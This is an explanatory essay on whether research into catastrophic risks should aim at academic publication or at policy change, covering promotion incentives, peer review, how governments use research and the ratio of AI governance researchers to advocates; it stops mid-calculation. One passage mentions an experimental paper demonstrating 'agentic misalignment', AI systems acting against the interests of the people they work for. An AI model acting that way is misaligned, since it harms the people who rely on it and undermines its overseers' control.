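# Publication or policy change: what research on catastrophic risks should aim at, and how institutions try to join the two

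## How academic careers and policy decisions work

A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale. The usual examples are engineered pandemics, nuclear war and advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars call the extreme case, a risk of human extinction, an existential risk. Researchers in this field include philosophers, computer scientists, biologists, economists and lawyers. Most of them trained at universities, which promote people largely for what they publish, and many chose the subject because they want to change how governments and companies behave.

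Researchers who study catastrophic risks can measure their success in two ways. Academic impact is influence on other scholars, usually counted in publications and citations. Policy impact means that research helped change what a government, company or international body decides. One project can have both, but a month spent on a briefing for officials leaves less time for papers, and a promotion committee may never see the briefing.

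### What universities reward

A research result normally enters the scholarly record when a journal or conference accepts the paper that reports it. The paper first goes through peer review, in which other specialists criticise the manuscript and advise an editor or programme chair whether to accept it. Many authors also post a preprint, a version that anyone can read before peer review or without it. Later papers that draw on the work cite it, and the number of citations is a rough measure of its influence. Committees that hire lecturers and professors look at a candidate's list of papers, as do the panels that award research grants. Those grants pay the doctoral students and junior researchers who write later papers. A short list early in a career therefore makes it harder both to get a job and to fund a group that could help produce more papers.

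The most important venues in AI research are annual conferences. NeurIPS, one of the largest, received 21,575 submissions in 2025 and 30,709 in 2026, according to *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026). About three reviewers read each paper, an area chair (a researcher who oversees a batch of submissions) weighs their scores, and roughly a quarter of the papers are accepted. NeurIPS submissions rose by 38% between 2024 and 2025, but the number of area chairs rose by only 19%, according to conference counts in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026).

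Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. In 2014 and again in 2021, NeurIPS gave a sample of its submissions to two independent committees, and both times, as Arbuzov and colleagues recount, the second committee rejected about half of what the first had accepted. Two committees picking a quarter of the papers at random would have shared only about a quarter of their choices, so the reviewers were detecting some real differences between papers. But near the cut-off, acceptance depended largely on which reviewers a paper was assigned. It therefore makes sense for researchers to submit often, and spending two years on one project, however useful, is too risky for someone on a three-year contract.

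Formal promotion rules vary more than academics' complaints about them suggest. Lim, D'Ippoliti and colleagues (2025), in *Regional and institutional trends in assessment for academic promotion*, collected 532 policies for promotion to full professor from 121 countries and weighted them by each country's number of researchers. Research outputs appear in 97% of the policies, success in raising funds in 79%, the number of publications in 61% and societal impact in 53%, while 73% do not mention citations. But Lim and colleagues recorded only whether a policy includes a criterion, and a university can list societal impact and give it almost no weight.

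Where a university publishes the weights it uses for promotion, they can be blunt. *When promotion becomes a bounty on publications* (Gautam, 2026) describes the rules at Tribhuvan University, the largest in Nepal. In open competition, the university gives most of the marks to publications. It requires a minimum number of articles and scores each one by the tier of its journal. It also divides the credit for an article according to each author's place in the list of names, so researchers lose marks by working with others.

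*The Hardness of Achieving Impact in AI for Social Impact Research* (Majumdar, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examines how such incentives affect slow, practical work. It draws on interviews, held between March and August 2025, with 26 researchers who build AI tools with hospitals, conservation groups and charities. One said that a doctoral student on such a project may spend months on engineering to get a system running in the field, with no clear route to a paper, while fellow students publish perhaps three papers a year. Another, early in their career, could find no venue for field work, so they wrote papers on methods and included the field project as an "application". Reviewers gave that part little weight, and much of the effort went into technical improvements that the interviewee considered unnecessary. One of the researchers who wrote the study admits to adding trivial theorems to please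 reviewers.

Working with partner organisations takes time that doesn't show up on a publication list. One interviewee waited a year and a half for a hospital contact who had stopped answering emails, then found a different hospital and submitted a grant application within three months. The same researcher spent a year persuading another partner to share its data, and eventually sent a student to work there as an intern. Several interviewees had met organisations that were wary because they expected academics to get a paper out of them and disappear, or because this had already happened to them. Once a tool works, somebody also has to maintain it, and academics get no credit for that.

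The 26 interviewees had an interest in the matter, since they would gain if universities gave more credit for their kind of work. All had published on such projects, so people who gave up and left are missing. Most were at universities in rich countries, and none of the projects concerned catastrophic risk. The mechanism still applies to policy work, because advising a ministry also takes months of building trust, has no predictable end and seldom produces anything a reviewer would call novel. Some correction is under way. Interviewees noted that several AI conferences now run special tracks for socially useful projects, and the UK's Research Excellence Framework (REF), the periodic assessment of university research that guides public funding, counts impact outside academia.

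### How a government decides

When a British minister proposes that AI developers must test their models for dangerous abilities before release, civil servants will almost certainly have written the proposal. A small team in one department drafts a paper with options, costs and a recommendation. Government lawyers, economists and scientific advisers comment on it. Political advisers check it against the party's promises, the Treasury asks who pays, and other departments with a stake can object. If the proposal needs a new law, specialist lawyers write the bill and Parliament amends it. In the United States, the staff of members and committees do most of the drafting in Congress, while federal agencies write the detailed rules under existing laws, normally publishing a draft for public comment first. Inside an AI company, even fewer people are involved. A few executives decide, with advice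 from a safety team and a release date to meet.

Outside researchers rarely draft policy themselves. They sit on advisory committees, answer public consultations, give evidence to legislators, or take calls from officials who have read their work.

Budgets, elections and parliamentary sessions also set the dates for policy decisions, and a bill lapses if Congress has not passed it by the end of its two-year term. A proposal backed by good evidence can still fail for political reasons, because it lacks votes, an ally or an industry objects, or the government promised the opposite last year. *Government and academia*, a 2026 report by the Institute for Government, a London think tank, says that the Covid pandemic raised officials' demand for quick summaries of existing evidence in place of long-form research. It also describes officials who want a clear way into academia but find many overlapping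 university initiatives.

Carol Weiss, an American sociologist who spent decades studying how officials use research, described Congress in a 2007 guest lecture. According to the class notes, published as MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, legislators spend about ten and a half minutes a day reading, and staff usually choose the material from the press. One person she studied openly filtered research by author and publisher and ignored sources that seemed too liberal. Politicians listened to lobbyists more readily than to researchers because they knew a lobbyist's bias, expected accuracy from someone with a reputation to lose, and could learn from the lobbyist exactly which part of a bill to change. These are a listener's notes on one legislature nearly twenty years ago, but the last point still applies because few academic papers offer draft wording for a clause.

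### Two communities and three uses of research

In the 1970s, the American social scientist Nathan Caplan proposed the two-communities theory, which people in this field still use. It holds that researchers and policymakers live in separate worlds, with different values, rewards and languages, and that this separation explains much of why policymakers neglect research.

Suppose the official drafting the testing rule phones a computer scientist on Tuesday and asks whether today's tests are good enough to write into law. The minister's paper is due on Friday. The scientist replies that it depends on the model, the test and the meaning of "dangerous", and that a proper comparison would take a year. That is the right answer by the standards of her profession. The official writes that experts disagree and moves on. Neither of them behaved badly, and ten more papers on testing would not have changed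 how the call went. If Caplan is right, the remedy is people who know both research and policy and can carry questions and findings between them.

Research on evidence use broadly supports the emphasis on personal contact. In *Improving the Influence of Evidence*, Guillot-Wright and Oliver find that the literature treats relationships as central but is much less clear about what that means in practice. A seat on a committee that meets twice a year, a joint project lasting some weeks and a trusted contact of many years are all relationships, but there is no reason to expect the same results from them.

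The theory also overstates how united each community is. One of Majumdar and colleagues' interviewees pitched an AI system for wildlife conservation to a senior official, who loved it, but the rangers said they needed better shoes and guns. A researcher who has won over "the policymakers" may have persuaded only one level of an organization.

Weiss's contribution was to ask what counts as using research in the first place. Scholars who built on her work, notably Pelz, settled on three kinds of use, as *Accelerating the conceptual use of behavioral health research in juvenile court decision-making* recounts. *Looking both ways*, a review of methods for assessing policy impact, defines them along these lines:

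- Instrumental use: research directly changes a particular decision, and the official knows it.
- Conceptual use: research gradually changes how decision-makers understand a problem, and any effect on policy is indirect. Weiss's own word for this was "enlightenment".
- Symbolic use: someone cites research to justify a position that they hold for other reasons.

A case from Weiss's lecture illustrates the difference. DARE was an American programme in which uniformed police officers visited classrooms for an hour a week to teach children aged ten to twelve to refuse drugs. At its peak, well over half of school districts ran it. Then evaluations, some of which assigned pupils to the programme at random, found that children who had taken it were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. The use of this research is instrumental if a district's drug-education officer reads the findings and cancels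 the programme. It is conceptual if officials who never read the evaluations gradually stop expecting a weekly lesson to determine what a teenager does five years later, and plan differently. It is symbolic if a superintendent who has already cut DARE to save money cites the evaluations to justify the decision to an angry school board.

The districts that Weiss studied kept the programme for years, some because they liked children and police officers getting to know each other, whatever its effect on drug use. About eight years after the first evaluations, many had cut it back or dropped it. Weiss saw this as enlightenment, but she also noted that teenage drug use had stopped being a national crisis, so the change cannot be credited to the research alone.

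The influence of research on policy is generally hard to trace. Instrumental use may leave a document behind, while conceptual use changes what people take for granted. Symbolic use is hard to detect because, as *Looking both ways* points out, officials may not admit to it or even notice it. Conceptual use may be the most common kind, even though it is the hardest to prove. Carrie Conaway, who has spent her career bringing research and policy closer together, cites a 1977 article by Weiss for the point that officials turn to research more to understand a problem than to find a solution. Weiss found that Congress, by contrast, most often used research to support a position already taken.

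### Why catastrophic risks are a special case

All of this applies to research on school meals as much as to research on extinction. Four features of catastrophic risk make it worse.

Researchers who study catastrophic risks have few past cases to examine. A road-safety researcher can compare thousands of crashes, but someone studying how AI might cause a global catastrophe has no past cases and must argue from theory, laboratory tests, near misses and analogies with other technologies, so reviewers have no agreed record to check the argument against.

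Successful prevention is hard to demonstrate because the disaster never happens. Before 1 January 2000, companies and governments spent heavily on repairing computer programs that stored the year as two digits. Very little broke, and people still argue about whether the repairs averted a disaster or the danger was always small. The conservation researchers could ask the rangers whether the tool helped, but researchers who help prevent a pandemic cannot identify the people who would have been harmed.

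Reducing catastrophic risks benefits everyone, including future generations, who cannot vote for it. A country that pays for early warning of engineered pathogens also protects its rivals, so each country has a reason to let others pay.

Policymakers may need a finding before anyone can test it well. AI companies release new models every few months, so a study that takes a year to run and several months to get through review may describe a system that people have already stopped using. One person interviewed by Majumdar and colleagues, speaking about disaster response, thought that even the best answer was meaningless if it came too late.

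These features explain why people who agree about the danger disagree about what researchers should do. The shortage of time is a reason to get rough findings to officials now. The shortage of feedback is a reason to wait for criticism from other scholars, which is one of the few checks available when a policy rests on a mistaken finding about a rare disaster, since decades may pass without anything happening to expose the mistake.

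Six organisations come up repeatedly in that disagreement. The Future of Humanity Institute was a University of Oxford research centre on large-scale risks and humanity's long-term prospects. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk is a research centre at the University of Cambridge. The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) is a non-profit that researches how governments and companies should manage AI. The Global Priorities Institute brought philosophers and economists together at Oxford to study how to do the most good with limited resources. MATS is a training programme that pairs newcomers to AI safety research with experienced mentors, and ERA is a Cambridge fellowship for people starting out in research on catastrophic risks.

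People who work in and around these institutions hold broadly three views of what their research should aim at. Some would put scholarly standards first, because they think only work that has survived expert criticism should influence a government. Others would start with an upcoming decision and do the research it requires, whether or not a journal would publish the result. Still others would train experts and develop proposals years ahead, so that both are ready for a policy window, the short period when a decision on an issue becomes politically possible.

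## The case for putting scholarly standards first

People who put scholarly standards first think that research on catastrophic risks should aim to be right and to convince other experts. They may still care about policy, but they think researchers serve it best by settling a question, so that officials, campaigners and companies can use the answer afterwards. If the computer scientist an official phoned about safety tests had offered a quick guess, it might have ended up in a law, and nobody in the department could have known it was a guess.

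### Errors, reputations and unforeseen uses

One argument for this view is that other specialists should critique a finding before anyone bases a policy on it. They can spot errors that its author missed, and events may not expose a mistake about a rare disaster for decades.

Expecting criticism helps researchers even before a reviewer reads the manuscript. In *Political Activism and Research Ethics*, Jones (2019) describes a theory by the cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber, who attribute much of science's progress to its demanding audience. Researchers who expect tough questions look for the weak points in their own work. Jones also cites experiments in which people reasoned more self-critically when they had to justify their judgments to others.

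In experiments that Jones describes, however, reviewers were more likely to recommend papers that fitted their theoretical or ideological views. In one, reviewers reacted differently to the same method depending on whether they agreed with the results. Review probably works best when at least one reviewer would like the paper to be wrong. Few people specialise in catastrophic risks, and those who do tend to share the author's worry, so an author who wants serious criticism may have to find a sceptic.

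A second argument is that scholarly standards earn researchers credibility. Officials who cannot check a technical claim judge it partly by who makes it, and a record of work that other experts accept is hard to fake. Researchers who want a government to listen to them in a crisis should therefore build that record beforehand. In *Existential Risk, Creativity & Well-Adapted Science* (2018), Adrian Currie, a philosopher of science then at the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, expects a young science of existential risk to get a lot of things wrong. Policymakers might act rashly on a bad finding, or stop listening after several apparent false alarms.

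But academic standing is only one way to earn trust. The lobbyists in Carol Weiss's account of Congress had a reputation for accuracy without publishing in journals. Standing is also an imperfect guide to who is right. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock compared experts' predictions of political and economic events, their doctorates, disciplines and years of experience made almost no difference to their accuracy. Jones reports that the most accurate forecasters looked for evidence against their own beliefs and revised their predictions. Training surely helps in judging whether a laboratory test would detect a dangerous ability in an AI model, which is a different task from predicting an election. Still, much advice on catastrophic risks includes a forecast, and an official has little reason to trust a forecast because a professor made it.

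The case for basic research is that nobody knows which questions about catastrophic risks will matter in twenty years. In Currie's account of the field, researchers don't have a full list of possible sources of existential risk and can't tell in advance which lines of research will be fruitful. Officials can commission work only on questions they already have, so some researchers should pursue questions that no official has asked, and other scholars are best placed to judge whether they do it well. This is a good argument for variety in research but a weaker one for letting journals choose the questions, since their editors can't foresee what will be useful either.

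The Global Priorities Institute, which has since closed, tried to make neglected questions, such as how much weight to give to people who will live in the distant future, respectable in philosophy and economics so that more academics could work on them. A doctoral student will hesitate to write about human extinction if the journals her examiners read have never published on the subject. Once a few good papers have appeared there, she can cite them, her examiners know what to compare her work with, and a department can hire her without defending the choice. The institute therefore produced mainly working papers and journal articles. Such papers can show that academics in a discipline have taken up a question, but not that any government has decided differently because of them, and an effect on policy could take decades to appear.

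### Why activism might spoil research

The political philosopher Bas van der Vossen makes a more demanding argument, that scholars who study politics have a moral duty to stay out of it (*In Defense of the Ivory Tower*, 2015).

He begins with two people at work. A surgeon goes out drinking the night before a major operation and turns up hung over. A chemist eats a sandwich over an experiment that she must keep free of contamination. Neither drinking nor eating is wrong in itself, and both people may get away with it. They act wrongly because their professions require them to take reasonable precautions against doing a bad job, and they took a needless risk. From there the argument has five steps:

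1. Anyone who enters a profession has a duty to take reasonable care to avoid whatever predictably makes them worse at it.
2. The job of political philosophers is to seek the truth about politics.
3. They therefore have a duty to take reasonable care to avoid whatever predictably makes them worse at seeking that truth.
4. Political activity predictably does so.
5. Political philosophers therefore have a duty to avoid political activity.

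These duties are prima facie, meaning that a stronger duty can override them. Van der Vossen's definition of political activity includes joining a party, donating to a campaign, volunteering for an advocacy group or putting a sign in the front yard. He applies the same duty to economists, psychologists, sociologists and anyone else who studies politics seriously.

Most of the evidence concerns the fourth step. The psychologist Geoffrey Cohen showed liberals and conservatives either a generous or a strict welfare policy. Without further information, liberals preferred the generous policy and conservatives the strict one. When Cohen told them which party supported the policy, they followed their own party, and the content of the policy made no significant difference. The political scientist Gabriel Lenz similarly found that voters in four countries tended to pick a politician they liked and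 then adopt that politician's views. Van der Vossen concludes that people who identify with a side rely on its positions instead of thinking for themselves.

Van der Vossen agrees that scholars should try to correct for their bias, but compares this to a chemist who keeps eating while working and tries to catch every crumb. People rarely notice their own bias, and when they do, they slip back into it. Careful logic doesn't solve the problem either, because bias also affects which premises a philosopher finds plausible. He proposes a division of labour in which philosophers work out what would be better and activists bring it about.

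The duty van der Vossen describes rules out less policy work than the title of his paper suggests. A researcher who studies AI regulation would breach it by volunteering for a campaign to halt AI development. But van der Vossen lets scholars write non-partisan newspaper articles and talk to politically active people, so explaining a finding to a parliamentary committee should be acceptable.

Van der Vossen argues that nobody can make the world better without knowing what would make it better, so even someone who expects a catastrophe should not put action before the search for truth. This is a good answer to people who don't care whether they are right, but not to a researcher who thinks the evidence is already strong enough. She could say that preventing human extinction overrides a professional duty. But most people with strong political convictions believe the stakes are high, and if conviction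 were enough to cancel the duty, the duty would bind only scholars who had no wish to campaign anyway.

### Is activism really the problem?

Jones accepts that scholars should guard against bias but rejects a blanket duty to avoid activism. He points out that van der Vossen's evidence is mostly about partisanship, which is related to activism but distinct from it. Most experiments on political bias do not assign people to campaign or not, so they cannot show how campaigning affects judgment. Strong partisans are both more biased and more active, but activism may have made them biased, biased people may be drawn to activism, or people with strong group loyalties may reason badly in any setting. Jones thinks there is some truth in each explanation, whereas van der Vossen's argument requires that activism itself causes much of the bias.

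Jones also points out that the argument relies on an unstated premise, that scholars can avoid politics with only a reasonable effort. Religious activity can strengthen group loyalties in a similar way, yet few people would ask researchers to give up their religion. Campaigning for disability rights may matter just as much to the parent of a disabled child. A philosopher who concludes that rich people should give more to charity would seem inconsistent if she didn't donate.

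An academy without activists might also miss details that people learn by running a campaign or serving in office, and that rarely reach the literature. Van der Vossen, answering a similar point by the philosopher Lea Ypi, says that scholars can learn these things by listening to activists. Jones replies that a hypothesis usually shapes what researchers ask in interviews, so some questions would never come up. He also doesn't think the university protects people from groupthink, since most academics lean left and so meet less disagreement at work than many other people do.

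*Ivory Towers and Concrete Flowers* (2025) extends the objection by arguing that some activism can reduce bias. People tend to accept existing institutions as natural, even ones that treat them badly. In the consciousness-raising groups of the 1970s, women compared experiences that each had thought were private misfortunes and found a pattern, which helped produce the concept of sexual harassment. The paper concedes that closed groups can also become echo chambers. In *Academic Activism Revisited* (2020), van der Vossen answers Jones and still defends the duty, specifying more carefully when and why activism is wrong.

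This exchange shows that, for research on catastrophic risks, belonging to a like-minded group may matter more than campaigning. A researcher whose friends, employer and funder all believe that AI could end humanity has a side to agree with, even if she has never signed a petition. So does a researcher in a department where everyone finds the idea silly. Avoiding campaigns would not help either of them much. Jones recommends training in recognising bias, practice in considering contrary evidence, and a politically wider range of editors and reviewers. Some experiments support such training, and these remedies would reach scholars who take no part in party politics.

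### What AI and biotechnology researchers say about policy

Van der Vossen worries about scholars who are too keen on politics, but many scientists who work on risky technologies are wary of it. For *Global Catastrophic Risk and the Drivers of Scientist Attitudes Towards Policy*, Nathan and Hyams (2022) interviewed fifteen researchers and technologists in universities, companies and civil society. About half worked on AI and half on biotechnology. Four fifths were in the United States and the rest in the European Union, and more than a third were at the top of their field.

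Nathan and Hyams started with their own contacts, asked them for further names, and then filled gaps in seniority, location, gender and familiarity with policy. They did not try to draw a representative sample. Interviews lasted between 30 and 80 minutes. They labelled recurring ideas in the transcripts, revised the labels as they reread, and grouped them into four themes.

One theme in the interviews is the "engineering mindset", an overriding interest in understanding how something works or in building it. A senior AI researcher preferred not to think about policy at all because he found it "boring and distressing". Another cared little even about applications and wanted to know what thinking is. Interviewees often described colleagues in these terms while presenting themselves as exceptions. We can't tell from the study whether scientists care more about policy than they admit to one another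 or whether the people who agreed to talk were unusual.

Interviewees said that researchers had to help govern their own fields because few others understood them. One said that the problem in biotechnology was finding anyone else willing to do it. Several praised an international consortium of companies that make DNA to order, although membership is largely voluntary and its members handle only about 80% of orders. The interviewees hardly mentioned a role for the wider public.

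Under the theme of "pure incentives", interviewees thought that incentives drive research, but they mostly meant money rather than publication, which academics complain about. Technical work pays best, so people with technical skills and an interest in policy leave Washington for California. Interviewees generally thought academic incentives help governance, because scientists who break the rules lose funding. One exception was dangerous discoveries, which academics tend to explore and publish because that is their job.

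The last theme, norms and persuasion, covers motives other than self-interest. Interviewees mentioned academic fashion and disasters that change a field's attitudes. A few said that effective altruism, a movement that encourages people to use evidence to do as much good as they can, keeps researchers working on governance. One interviewee described a project to predict what a DNA sequence does from the sequence alone, which would make it easier to screen orders for dangerous DNA. The task was tedious and had a reputation for being unsolvable, and funders preferred more exciting work, such as making new materials.

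Interviews with fifteen people can illustrate such attitudes but can't show how common they are. The journal received the manuscript in January 2021, nearly two years before ChatGPT made AI policy an everyday topic of debate, so AI researchers may answer differently now. The interviews still give defenders of scholarly standards some support, because curiosity motivates good scientists and a research system that ignored it would lose them.

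Curiosity also creates a problem that Nathan and Hyams call "Collingridge misalignment", after David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology has matured it may be too entrenched to reform. Early-stage researchers therefore have more influence than they realise, but the engineering mindset keeps them busy with the technology itself. Those who do worry about the risks often work in a neighbouring field. One interviewee, who worked in DNA synthesis, was amazed that protein designers had no comparable safety norms. The neglected work on DNA sequences also had a foreseeable use, which weakens the case for trusting scholarly interest to lead researchers to the important questions.

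### Does academic science reward the wrong kind of search?

Currie argues that universities, journals and funders reward cautious research, but that studying existential risk requires creative research. His objection would apply even if every reviewer were fair and every scholar avoided politics.

Currie uses "creativity" to mean a way of searching for solutions. Someone who sees the numbers 1, 3, 5, 7 will probably guess that 9 comes next, because experience has taught them to expect that pattern, though other rules would also fit. Currie calls a search "cold" if it stays close to prior expectations and "hot" if it makes large jumps, trying ideas that seem unlikely or have failed before. In his sense, the more likely a person is to try solutions far from what they already believed, the more creative they are. He borrows the contrast partly from experiments in which young children were generally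 less efficient than adults but did better when the answer followed an unusual pattern.

A community is creative if its members together are likely to explore a wide range of solutions, even if none of them is especially creative individually. Cautious researchers can explore many solutions between them if they start from very different assumptions. A group of adventurous researchers may learn little if they lose track of what others have tried.

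The first half of Currie's argument concerns incentives and develops an account by the philosopher Kyle Stanford. When science became a profession, scientists came to depend on the approval of their peers. After the Second World War, governments increasingly funded projects through competitive peer review, which favours proposals with clear goals and likely results. Research then moved into large laboratories, where junior scientists cannot choose their own direction and a leader who takes a chance on a strange idea also puts those scientists' careers at risk. Jobs are also scarce, which gives doctoral students good reason to play safe. Currie cites a 2017 editorial in *Nature*, according to which only three or four in every hundred British doctoral students would get a permanent university post.

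The best-known journals prefer work at the core of their discipline, so interdisciplinary work tends to appear in less prestigious places. Scientists also face what the philosopher Huw Price calls a reputation trap, in which merely taking a disreputable idea seriously can damage their reputation. The Global Priorities Institute was in effect trying to remove such a trap.

Currie then argues that the risks themselves are hard to study. Researchers lack past cases and have to deal with tangled systems in which one failure sets off others. An extreme solar flare, for example, could knock out all satellites, but the effects on trade, health and politics would depend on how each disruption worsened the rest. There may also be dangers nobody has thought of. Researchers therefore cannot just refine an established method. Currie compares them to palaeontologists, who have only scattered traces of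 the past and make progress by speculating, borrowing methods and using partial analogies.

If universities reward cold searches and existential risk requires hot ones, the incentives are wrong for the subject. Currie calls a scientific community "well adapted" when its incentives promote the results that people want from it, given what it can find out and how. A funder could spend heavily on an important question, such as engineered pandemics, and still get safe, narrow papers because the applicants need their next job.

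A defender of scholarly standards might answer that Currie grants cold searches may be best in most of science, and calls his list of pressures speculative and probably incomplete. He argues informally and does not measure how creative scientists are. His definition also does not clearly separate a creative search from a chaotic one. A community that makes large jumps will produce many bad ideas, and somebody has to find the good ones. Expert criticism is suited to that job, and it matters more when false alarms could damage the field's credibility.

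A defender of scholarly standards can also adopt most of Currie's suggestions. He mentions *PLOS ONE*, a journal that publishes any result its reviewers judge methodologically sound, and the US National Science Foundation's grants for exploratory work. Both keep some form of expert judgment but change what the experts reward. A creative community can also consist of cautious individuals, so a philosopher, an economist and a virologist could each meet the standards of their own discipline and still explore widely as a group.

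Anyone who gives this answer defends criticism but has to give up the claim that success in today's journals and job markets is a good measure of valuable research. Reviewers who reject an unfamiliar question because it doesn't belong in their field have not found an error in it. Scholarly standards should mean that someone competent has tried hard to show that a result is wrong, and a prestigious publication is at best a rough sign that this has happened.

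Currie objects to funders who demand explicit goals and likely results in advance. A government department that needs an answer within days leaves even less room for strange ideas, so his argument does not support letting governments choose the questions either.

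## The case for aiming research at decisions

People who want to aim research at decisions think researchers should find out what governments and companies are about to decide, work on whatever could change those decisions, and judge the work by whether anyone acts differently because of it.

Information improves a decision only if some possible finding would change it. Suppose a minister has to choose whether AI developers must test their models before release. A two-year study of what "responsibility" means when a machine causes harm might be excellent philosophy, but it won't help her decide if she would make the same choice whatever its conclusion. A six-week comparison of the available tests could change her mind, for instance by showing that the cheapest one misses most of the models' dangerous abilities. On this view, the comparison is the better project even if no journal will publish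 it.

### Fundamental and action-guiding research

Supporters of aiming research at decisions distinguish fundamental from action-guiding research. Fundamental research improves our understanding of a problem, or of which problems deserve attention first. Action-guiding research compares the options and ends in a proposal that someone could adopt. Much research falls between the two, and few people want to abolish either kind. Supporters argue that researchers on catastrophic risks do too much fundamental work and put too little effort into getting results to the people who could use them.

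Before starting a project, a researcher can ask who would read the result and why they would do something different. The answer has to be based on what will influence decision-makers, which may differ a lot from what should. A new theory of rational choice might have implications for how a president should handle a nuclear crisis, but it will do very little to reduce the risk of nuclear war if there is almost no chance that the president's advisers will read it.

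Researchers who care about outcomes can still choose work that doesn't inform decisions. Abstract problems are more fun to discuss, and colleagues admire work that seems clever and complicated. Researchers also rarely find out whether their work changed anything, so they can go on believing that the topic they enjoy is the important one. Universities sometimes make this worse. One university fund paid for a trip to show a poster to 35 people. A year later, it refused to pay for a specialist in AI governance to travel to present research to government decision-makers, because the event was not an academic conference.

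There are three common defences of fundamental research. One is that in some areas nobody knows enough to recommend anything, so the groundwork has to come first. Supporters of action-guiding research accept this for some areas, but answer that long chains of steps tend to break. If an idea has to pass through four people before it reaches a minister, and each has an even chance of passing it on, it will arrive about once in sixteen times. (The odds are invented, but the multiplication is the point.)

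The next defence is that fundamental questions are sometimes more neglected, so a researcher can do more good there than by competing for officials' attention. Supporters of action-guiding research reply that many practical questions are neglected too. The last defence is that a topic that looks useless today may matter in ten years, and officials will then consult whoever has spent those years studying it. Supporters mostly concede this, and ask only that researchers prefer topics likely to become mainstream.

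That concession is larger than it looks if Currie is right that researchers can't tell in advance which lines of work will be fruitful. Asking who will act differently also suits instrumental use of research much better than conceptual use. For example, nobody could have named in advance the officials who gradually stopped expecting a weekly police lesson to keep teenagers off drugs.

Critics of fundamental research sometimes refuse to name examples because they don't want to antagonise colleagues. Readers have objected that this makes the complaint impossible to test, since each person can agree while thinking of a different useless paper. The critics' one piece of evidence is that governments had few finished AI proposals to use after ChatGPT appeared, despite years of funding for governance research. A practitioner who writes AI policies for organisations replied that off-the-shelf proposals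 don't really exist, because a workable one depends on too many factors. If so, researchers would do better to help officials while they draft than to prepare finished plans in advance.

### Three researchers for every advocate

In *An Activist View of AI Governance*, a 2025 sequence of essays, Jason Green-Lowe argues that the United States has far too many AI governance researchers and far too few people talking to politicians about the subject. He supports this with examples and a headcount.

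Green-Lowe was executive director of the Center for AI Policy, a small group that lobbied Congress for AI safety laws. Before that, he spent over a decade as a product-safety litigator and an adviser on non-profit compliance, according to the Center for AI Policy's staff page, *Jason Green-Lowe*. He had a direct interest in his conclusion, since most large funders in AI safety had turned his group down, he expected his staff to need other jobs soon, and the first essay asked readers for donations. The group has since closed.

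His premise is that ignorance is no longer the main problem. A company that releases a dangerous model early collects the profits and bears only part of the harm, so its executives have a reason to hurry. A government, unlike another paper on the subject, can change that incentive.

Green-Lowe based his count on organisations' websites, with some help from LinkedIn. He classed people with titles such as "researcher", "fellow" or "policy analyst" as researchers, and people in government relations, communications or engagement as advocates. He divided managers and support staff according to what their organisation did, and counted some people as half-time. He arrived at 202.5 full-time-equivalent researchers and 55.75 advocates, about 3.6 to one, and was confident that the true ratio by his method was between three and four to one.

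He left out government employees, most students, professors with no link to a policy institute, and technical researchers who try to make AI models safer. He also excluded organisations that mainly recruit, raise funds or run conferences, and people who want to speed AI up or leave every decision to individual companies.

Some of his choices lower the ratio and others raise it, but advocates are the minority either way. He omitted his own ten staff, and if all ten were advocates, including them would lower it to about 3.1. He also omitted researchers based in Britain, among them 32 at GovAI, 20 at Apollo Research and 12 at the Center on Long-Term Risk, and the 22 staff of Epoch AI, which studies trends in the technology. Instead adding all of those as researchers would raise the ratio to about 5.2.

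Green-Lowe kept the list private because some organisations prefer a low profile, though he offered to show it to people with a good reason to see it. Anyone can repeat the exercise from public information, but without the list they can't see how he classified, for example, a think-tank analyst who briefs congressional staff every week.

He also allowed for researchers who advocate. If 200 researchers spend a tenth of their time on advocacy, research loses the equivalent of 20 full-time people. He assumed they are half as effective per hour as professional advocates, since they get less practice and have fewer contacts, so advocacy gains the equivalent of 10. The split between research and advocacy becomes roughly 180 to 65, still nearly three to one.

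### How far is a paper from a law?

A lopsided ratio can be reasonable, but Green-Lowe thinks this one is a mistake because governance researchers do good mostly by helping advocates, and the value of that help depends on how many people receive it. A builder with a crew of a thousand should employ a full-time surveyor, but in a crew of two, that would leave only one person to put up the walls.

The problem gets worse when the help is indirect. A training run prepares someone for a marathon. Better shoes improve the training, reviews help in choosing the shoes, a faster browser loads the reviews sooner, and some knowledge of HTML might help in choosing the browser. Nobody sensible trains for a marathon by learning HTML. Green-Lowe sorts work on AI governance in the same way, by the number of steps between it and a change in developers' incentives:

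| Steps away | Kind of work | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Government | Congress passes a law that penalises reckless developers |
| 1 | Politics | An advocate gives a senator questions to ask at a hearing |
| 2 | Drafting | A lawyer writes a model bill, or a pollster measures support for it |
| 3 | Commentary | A paper argues about how much computing power should bring a model under a rule |
| 4 | Theory | A paper classifies the risks of AI or forecasts its effect on productivity |

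Green-Lowe would put perhaps 10% or 20% of the field into drafting and most of the rest into advocacy. Much of the research he has seen belongs in the bottom row. One example is a 73-page report by RAND, an American research organisation, on whether AI could cause human extinction. The report mainly recommends further research. It also suggests smaller nuclear stockpiles and better pandemic preparation, but doesn't specify who should carry these out. Green-Lowe considers it excellent research that is unlikely to affect any developer's behaviour.

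He says researchers who can't or won't become advocates should do work that is one step closer to the decision. Someone who writes theory could comment on a particular bill, and someone who comments on bills could draft one. After four weeks' work on a paper, they should spend eight hours trying to get it to someone with some power to decide.

Counting steps is useful but crude, because it ignores how many people can use a result. Green-Lowe grants that the first study of which curable diseases get too little attention could help a million doctors and nurses, but he objects that the 200th study of AI risk can help only about 60 advocates. His case would therefore weaken if the number of advocates grew.

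Advocates also sometimes need research that nobody designed for them. Charbel-Raphaël, who runs the French think tank CeSIA, restated much of Green-Lowe's argument in July 2026 in *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*. In all his presentations to policymakers, he uses an experimental paper that demonstrates "agentic misalignment", in which AI systems act against the interests of the people they work for. He used to think researchers had produced enough such demonstrations, but now thinks he was wrong. Green-Lowe does not object to technical research, but a funder who ranked projects by how directly they bear on legislation would have put this one near the bottom.

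### What a different split might achieve

A small calculation, purely an illustration, shows how much the split could matter. Let A be the number of advocates and R the number of researchers, and suppose that

influence = √(A × R)

Under this formula, advocates achieve nothing without research and researchers achieve nothing without advocates. Adding people of one kind helps less and less.

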